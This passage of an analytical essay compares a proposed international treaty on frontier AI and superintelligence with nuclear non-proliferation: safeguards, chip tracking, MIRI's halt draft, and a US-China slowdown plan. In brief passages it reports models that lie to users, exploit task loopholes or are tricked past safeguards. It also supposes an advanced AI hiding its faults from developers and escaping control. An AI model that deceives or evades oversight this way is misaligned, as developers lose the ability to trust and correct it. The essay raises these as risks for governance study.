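# An advanced AI treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and whether cooperation could last

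## How the nuclear non-proliferation treaty works, and what an AI treaty would control

An AI non-proliferation treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It would borrow inspections, supply controls and bargains from the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Some proposals address future superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No binding treaty of this kind existed in early December 2026. Could rival states, above all the United States and China, agree to limit frontier AI, and would each then keep its word?

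No world government can enforce such a promise, so each side must continue to want to keep it. Suppose two bakeries on the same street agree to close on Sundays. Both owners want the day off, but either could take the other's customers by opening alone. The agreement holds if each can see whether the other is open and expects that earning extra one Sunday would mean losing all later Sundays off. Game theorists call this a cooperative equilibrium, a situation in which every party restrains itself and none gains by being the only one to stop. Opening anyway is defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. A baker who serves regulars through the back door is also defecting, but the neighbour takes longer to find out. Much of the nuclear regime exists to detect secret defection sooner.

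Writers on catastrophic AI risk cite the nuclear non-proliferation regime more often than any other precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several liken controls on computer chips to controls on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms.

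### The bargain in the treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. Its roughly 191 parties are either nuclear-weapon states, which made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, or non-nuclear-weapon states. The five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party remains a non-nuclear-weapon state, however far its technology advances.

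The text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles, and a few of them set out the bargain. In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear state make or acquire them. In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive such weapons, make them or seek help in making them.

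Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept safeguards. These are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based body founded in 1957, uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III also bars all parties from supplying a non-nuclear state with fissile material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

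In return, the treaty promises the non-nuclear states two things. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls on parties that can share equipment, materials and knowledge to do so. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but sets no deadline or warhead limit. The exchange is lopsided because the non-nuclear states give up weapons immediately and under inspection, while the nuclear states undertake to negotiate.

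The treaty also provides reassurance, a benefit that the articles do not list and that probably matters most for AI. A government that would want a bomb only if its neighbour had one can do without, provided it believes the neighbour is doing the same. Inspections give it grounds for that belief. They also let a state with nothing to hide prove it, which is hard to do by assertion alone.

The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, but Article X lets any of them withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of what those events are. No one else has to accept its reasons. Together with Article IV, this lets a state lawfully get close to a weapon. It can build enrichment plants, which raise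 the share of the fissile isotope in uranium, run them for years under inspection, and then withdraw. The other parties' protection then depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs, once it starts to cheat or withdraws, to gain the capability the treaty forbids. Three months' notice is a useful warning if breakout takes years, but is of little use if it takes weeks.

### How inspectors check

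A non-nuclear state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities. The state then declares what material it holds and where, gives the agency the design of each facility, and announces transfers in advance.

Accounting comes next. In its guide to safeguards, the IAEA (2020) likens this to the audit of a bank. Inspectors compare a facility's own books with what the state has reported to Vienna, and then check that the material is physically there. The arithmetic is simple:

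material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a perfect plant the answer would be zero. Real measurements carry errors, so a plant that handles tonnes of powder or liquid will nearly always show some remainder, and inspectors have to judge whether error alone could explain it. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation with detectors, and send small samples to laboratories for exact analysis. Their unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a bomb. In 2018 the agency had 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards.

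Inspectors cannot be in every plant all year, so between visits they rely on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container, and on cameras and detectors, some of which send data directly to Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cloth and test the cloth for traces of nuclear material, since a plant that has secretly enriched uranium to weapons grade is hard to clean completely. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field in 191 states during 2025. It also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The inspectorate is small, with around 275 people when the agency published its guide.

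Speed matters as much as accuracy, and the agency sets itself deadlines. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) said it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. It also directs its effort by breakout time, though in other terms. According to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025), analysts map each plausible route by which a given state could get material for a weapon, and estimate whether the state would need two years or less, two to five years, or more than five to complete it. The agency checks short routes, and routes through the most sensitive materials, more often and more intensively.

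If a state's nuclear material accounts do not balance, or it refuses access, the agency first asks for an explanation. It cannot seize material or punish anyone, but it can report the state to the Security Council through its Board of Governors, a body of member governments. According to Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025), this may bring diplomatic pressure, sanctions or calls for more negotiation. The Board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, according to the NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. The last stage of enforcement is therefore political, and the Council's five permanent members, each with a veto, are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. This is tolerable for the NPT because its inspections are mostly about other countries. An AI treaty that sent complaints to the same council would give a veto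 to the two governments whose compliance mattered most.

### What "strengthened" safeguards means

Until the 1990s, inspectors were good at checking what a state had declared but had little means of finding what it had left out. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement in force, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly inside its declared nuclear programme. Problems with North Korea's declarations followed soon after. The agency started a reform programme at the end of 1993. Its existing powers allowed some new methods, such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery, but others needed new legal authority. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997 to provide that authority.

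A state that adopts the protocol has to tell the agency about its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste. It must also report related research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain access to every building on a nuclear site and may take environmental samples far beyond it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, they must give at least 24 hours' notice to visit a location the state has not declared, and at least two hours' notice for certain inspections at declared facilities, or less in exceptional circumstances.

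The extra access allows the IAEA to conclude, after a long evaluation, that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can conclude this only about the material the state declared. For 2024, the IAEA reached the wider conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. For another 61, it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

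The protocol is also voluntary. By mid-2025 it was in force in 144 states, while 47 states with safeguards agreements had not yet brought one into force. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reported that the planned deal on civil nuclear cooperation omits the protocol, but that the agency's head was satisfied with its inspection terms. Inspectors may visit with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* points out. Such visits would not expose a programme located elsewhere.

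"Strengthened" non-proliferation therefore means that inspectors may look for what a state has not declared, go there at short notice, and track equipment and research as well as nuclear material. The corresponding worry for AI is a secret project that runs on undeclared chips in breach of an agreement. A treaty that let inspectors visit only the data centres a government had declared would repeat the weakness that Iraq exposed.

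### What an AI treaty could take hold of

Nuclear safeguards work because a bomb needs a scarce physical material that inspectors can measure. Frontier AI is software, which anyone can copy, but making it takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI. During training, a model adjusts its billions of internal numbers by working through data. The amount of computation this takes is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the compute behind the leading models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. They call a limit on compute an indirect stand-in for danger, but prefer it because regulators can quantify it before a risky model exists. Tests of a finished model come later and can miss hazards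 that nobody thought to test for.

Nearly all of this compute comes from specialised chips, which come from very few places. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* distinguishes three main parts: the logic die, which does the calculating; high-bandwidth memory, stacked next to it; and advanced packaging, which joins the two on one base. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the finest patterns on the die. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the advanced logic. It also does about 90 per cent of the packaging, according to market shares in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. The memory comes from three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. One designer supplies about 86 per cent of the finished AI chips.

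Controls on AI chips are conceivable because only a handful of factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the most common type of AI chip, describes a scheme in which authorities follow every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled facility. By default, the scheme would not allow transfers of chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. Authorities would also have to find the chips already sold. Chipmaking may not stay this concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that export controls would lose their leverage if advanced chipmaking spread to more countries. China's Huawei already makes its own AI chips.

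Most chips go from the factory to large data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its data do not cover every owner and would miss hidden stocks. Still, inspectors would know where to begin, and much of the work would fall on American companies.

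The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that wants to stop progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two legal thresholds for the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper threshold is strict by the standards of 2025, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public by then, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, but does not ban them.

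To make the thresholds enforceable, the draft would ban anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. This limit might work because, if each chip does roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, sixteen would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need about two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors at monitored facilities would first have to determine whether chips were training new models or only running existing ones, which the draft would still allow.

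Finally, the draft controls research, the least tangible of its targets. Better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed compute threshold permits stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the monitoring, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means.

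Each of these has a rough nuclear counterpart:

| What an AI treaty would control | Nuclear counterpart | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Fissile material | Count, track and account for it |
| Large data centres | Enrichment plants | Declare and inspect them |
| Chipmaking equipment, above all lithography machines | Equipment for producing fissile material | Restrict exports |
| Training runs above a threshold | Manufacture of a nuclear weapon | Prohibit |
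| Research towards superintelligence | Fuel-cycle research | Prohibit for AI; declare, under the Additional Protocol, for nuclear |

The draft treaty differs from the NPT in whom it binds. The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and accept inspection only under voluntary agreements, at facilities chosen from those they offer. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China under the same limits as every other country, because a halt that exempted the countries leading AI development would stop very little of it.

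The treaties also differ in how their rules change. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's Board. The treaty can be this rigid because the definition of fissile material does not shift from year to year. A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have the power to revise it quickly. The draft gives that power to an executive council that would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could change the threshold quickly if both agreed.

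## The case for an international halt

Limits this strict would stop the leading companies from training new models even as large as those they had in 2025, and only a grave danger could justify that. A halt treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until its parties judged it safe to continue. Its supporters argue that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that one out of control would harm every country, including the one that built it. They conclude that a country would gain nothing by building one first.

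### Why arriving first might be worthless

A modern AI model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules engineers write line by line. Even the people who trained it cannot say with certainty why it made a particular choice or what it would do in unfamiliar circumstances. Making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, known as alignment, is an unsolved problem. Scher and colleagues see little sign that developers will solve it in time, since they have not solved easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing what developers tried to block, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. Developers can correct a weak model and try again, but they might never get the chance to correct a system far more capable than they are if it pursued the wrong goal.

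This changes the incentive to race. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) noted that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues share the worry but base their case on a lower risk of about 10 per cent, which many experts accept. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely, so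 Scher and colleagues consider even 10 per cent far too high.

The argument depends more on the size of the risk than this suggests. If disaster is nearly certain, the leading country gains nothing by continuing. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, it gets what it wanted nine times out of ten. A one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is an excellent reason to stop, but a government that fears its rival more than it fears the AI might still take the risk.

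A halt would also have to include nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Readers who accept that advanced AI is dangerous may still doubt that a treaty is the right response. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that Yudkowsky and Soares make a much fuller case for the danger than for the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that states must enact it now.

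Scher and colleagues make a fairly good case for halting before a dangerous model exists. No one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, which Scher likens to driving towards a cliff in fog. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which requires more intrusive checks. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret data centres. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

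The case for this particular remedy is weaker, because it consists mostly of objections to the alternatives, which do not show that a treaty would hold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible than restricting its capabilities. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour attackers, and that even where defenders eventually prevail, attackers may have the advantage first. Others would pause briefly and have AI systems do the alignment research. According to the draft, early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

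### What the parties would have to do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft in November 2025, and a conference version followed in July 2026. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A new inspection agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, check how they are used, oversee research and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

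The two compute thresholds, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, apply to new models, and a third limit covers existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, so the draft would ban large modifications to them by prohibiting any further training above 10²³ FLOP.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit all its training code and an estimate of the computation, and let inspectors examine its data under supervision. It could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to consent in writing before training began. This rule would apply in every member state, so even a French company with a medium-sized project would need American and Chinese permission. The agency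 could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, unless the United States or China objected.

Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster above the 16-H100 limit and bring it into a declared facility. They would also submit a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving any AI chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Broken chips would still have to be accounted for until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they were, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters could also keep their property, but might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely.

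Factories could make AI chips only where inspectors could track the output, and the Council could cap annual production so that no state stockpiled chips for a quick breakout. If inspectors in a data centre could not tell whether chips were training a model or only running one, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft allows existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to do much to create superintelligence by themselves. Models have become far more capable since then, so negotiators would need to revisit this assumption early.

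The ban on research is meant to stop developers from finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no permission, would then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

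The draft would restrict work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips and ways to make them. The agency would class each activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning subject to its review. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research anywhere. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The leading AI companies together employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But Scher called checking compliance with the ban one of the plan's weak points.

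### Who could order an inspection

A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place the host has not declared. Once the Council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, though it would not have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But the draft has the Council decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The UN Security Council has the same weakness, as the previous section described, but with five vetoes instead of two. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and giving them access to everything the agency learns. The later section on cheating covers how well that would expose a hidden project.

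*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has the same compute thresholds as Scher and colleagues' draft but would remove the veto. An International Superintelligence Agency would answer to a conference in which every party has one vote, and to a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by the conference. A simple majority could send inspectors anywhere, including to the United States and China. The draft also restricts more research, including all work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine checks.

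The majority council is fairer to smaller states and harder for a great power to obstruct, which would also make Washington and Beijing less likely to join it. The proposal for it acknowledges that it was not written by policymakers or by people who know international law well. The later draft looks like a concession to what the two powers might sign.

### Enforcement, up to military strikes

A state accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions, though again only if both members agreed.

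Article XII allows any party with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence to take what the draft calls protective actions, whether or not the offender has joined the treaty. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy data centres by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to annex land or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression. The Council reviews the action, but the attacker does not need its permission first.

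Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. As precedents they cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, so a strike on a data centre in either country would risk nuclear retaliation, even if the victim had promised not to regard it as aggression. The threat is credible against a small state with a secret project, but probably much weaker against the two countries most able to build superintelligence, and the agreement would depend on their continuing to want it.

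Some states might never join the treaty. In an article on this objection, MIRI proposes to make joining more attractive than staying out. Members would gain access to the coalition's computing centres for approved uses, and poorer members would get technical help and help with costs. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would refuse to import their AI services. Existing chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would lose value. MIRI admits that some researchers might move abroad and that companies would lobby their governments to stay out. It also accepts that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel its hardware advantage, though it expects this to take many years.

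### Reaching the agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. They sketch six stages, as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other of major training runs.
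3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, with the solutions in place.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came. Tracking chips and testing inspection methods would help any agreement, including a looser one that allowed development to continue. The difficult step is from the third stage to the fourth, when both governments would have to halt the training of new frontier models rather than just report it.

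### What the draft copies from the NPT

Of the fifteen articles, seven borrow something recognisable from the NPT or the IAEA's safeguards:

| Article | What it takes from the nuclear regime | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | The NPT's opening pledge not to spread nuclear weapons | Forbids building superintelligence at all; parties must also assist, or not impede, efforts to stop others |
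| III. Institutions | The IAEA's Board of Governors | A council of two, each with a veto |
| VI. Chip production | The NPT's controls on supplying nuclear material and equipment | Tracks each new AI chip from the factory; normally refuses sales to non-members |
| VII. Chip use | IAEA inspectors and cameras inside plants | Inspectors must establish what the chips are computing |
| IX. Checks on research | Interviews during inspections under the Additional Protocol | Follows the employment of individual researchers |
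| XIV. Revision | A review conference every five years | A review every three years; the council alone can amend |
| XV. Withdrawal | The right to leave over "extraordinary events" | Twelve months' notice instead of three, and the surrender of chips |

The preamble also follows the NPT's. Much of the rest comes from other arms-control agreements. The cap on training runs has a precedent in a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, the chip register resembles the data exchanges under the START I treaty on long-range missiles, and the challenge inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such provisions are feasible, but that they do not guarantee the provisions would work for AI.

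Nuclear weapons existed and were familiar when states signed the NPT, but a halt treaty would forbid something that no one has built and that inspectors might not recognise in time. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no one could safely test for that, the article requires the parties to presume that any developer exceeding the training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. A company that broke the limits to build a better translation program would legally be in the same position as one trying to build superintelligence.

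The draft also has much less room for failure than the NPT, which has survived although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons outside it. If the argument for a halt is correct, a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the agreement's purpose. The draft therefore binds the countries leading in AI too, and its inspections and threats go far beyond those of the NPT.

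### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI and hurt industry and financial markets. Scher compared the $10 billion market for the ozone-damaging chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out with the $4 trillion stock market value of Nvidia alone. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a halt would meet much stronger resistance than the Protocol did.

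The United States would give up its technological lead, since both countries would stop at the same level. This gives Washington a reason to refuse that Beijing does not share. Inspections could also expose commercial and military secrets, because foreign officials would see training code and data and enter sensitive sites. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats whether states would accept such monitoring, and whether it would work, as central questions for any moratorium.

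The last drawback is a loss of political freedom. Governments would concentrate AI hardware in fewer places, monitor how people use it and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse all three powers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse. If a company managed to align a superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, and they could gain unrivalled economic and military power.

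That answer is reasonable but awkward for the rest of the case. The main argument is that a leader gains nothing, yet in this answer the leader wins everything. Both can be true, since the first applies if control fails and the second if it succeeds. But a government that trusted its own engineers to keep control would still have a strong reason to race.

Both versions of the draft also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* responds that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a surge of public support suddenly creates it. Governments have changed course this way before, but nobody can count on it happening again.

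### How a halt could end

A government might accept a halt for a few years but refuse an indefinite one, and supporters disagree on when a halt should end. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. In the institute's polling, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans. The American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September would make the ban permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill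 to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Scher and colleagues fall in between. Their agreement has no expiry date, and they suggest it might last for decades. Conditions for lifting it could include years of success in alignment research, an established expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open, and each condition could be disputed. Under the Council's rules, either power could keep the limits in place by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met.

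In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed eight earlier regimes: the START, Washington Naval and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties, the NPT, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None specifies what would count as success and so end the treaty. They mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have little to copy when deciding what should bring it to an end.

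Finke proposes four tests for any condition that would relax the limits. Accuracy asks whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. Verifiability asks whether all parties could agree that someone had met it. Sovereignty concerns how free each state remains to act on its own judgement, and precedent concerns whether similar conditions have worked before. He would give accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades for the main candidates are these:

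| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

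If the halt ends on a fixed date, anyone can check whether that date has passed, but its passing is no evidence that AI has become safe. A period without incidents is better evidence, though someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents on purpose, and systems that behave well under the limits might not behave well once they are lifted.

Progress in safety is the right thing to measure, but it is hard to measure well. Finke gives the example of a safeguard meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking it, and none defeated it on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier test would have relaxed its limits too soon.

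He recommends postponing the choice but setting a deadline for it. The limits would apply from the start and last for an initial five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, which would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research on the ozone layer before they agreed to binding cuts.

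This answers part of the objection. Governments would know when they would next have a choice, which should make signing easier, but they still wouldn't know what evidence of safety would be enough. And because an extension requires agreement, a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse one and wait for the halt to expire. Finke himself warns that companies confident of expiry would spend the preceding months preparing to expand.

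Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The period is meant to free members to respond if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took about four, and Finke uses the shorter time. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 72 per cent of the notice periods were longer. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

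Scher and colleagues want states to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing because they worry more about a state that leaves than one that never joined. During that period, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face action under Article XII after leaving. They also mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

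For the two leading powers, the longer period seems safer. Construction time is a sensible measure for an outsider that still has to build, but the United States and China would already have their chips installed and running under inspection. Under Finke's terms, either could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. Yet a great power may be unwilling to sign a treaty that it can leave only by giving up its chips.

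## The case for a joint slowdown by the United States and China

Under a halt, both powers would have to forgo better AI for as long as it lasted, so each would always have a reason to leave. Some researchers therefore prefer a joint slowdown, in which both would keep developing AI at a capped pace that each could check. Both economies would gain from AI every year the deal held, and a government that left would give up a benefit it already had.

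The fullest proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, published in July 2026. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is also a story told year by year, but the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives it only a small chance of coming true. It assumes that the American government chooses wisely throughout and that other governments act as the group thinks they really would. In the story, a deal delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

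The plan's main aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind it, thinks there is an even chance that AI will fully automate this research by the end of 2028. He thinks developers would then have far too little time to make each new system safe, particularly if a clever one could hide its faults until it no longer needed to. The plan would ban such an explosion but allow slower progress.

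### Getting hold of the chips

Like the halt draft, the plan starts with hardware. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that Washington and Beijing would first take joint control of new chips. They would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send auditors to check compliance.

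The governments would then trace the chips already in use. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the others. The authors expect to miss only 1 or 2 per cent, an estimate examined in the later section on cheating. Smuggling could spoil this step even if neither government meant to cheat. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo pointed out that Beijing may not know where smuggled chips are, which would leave it unable to prove its good faith to Washington. He favours either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

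Next, the chips go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. In the scenario, both countries stop all new training for about six months in 2029. Engineers use the time to refit existing data centres so that they can run models for customers but not carry out large training runs, and to build new, open ones for training. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each later data centre. Much of this equipment does not yet exist at scale. Without it, he says, inspectors could still visit every site and confirm that the chips were switched off, but the chips' owners would lose all the business that had run on them.

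Training then resumes under a ceiling on models' capabilities. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train the models, each country regulates its own companies, and both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Other countries join later, in return for access to the models and a share of the wealth. A ceiling on capability limits the danger more directly than the halt draft's limit on computation, but inspectors can measure computation far more easily than capability.

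### What each side could see

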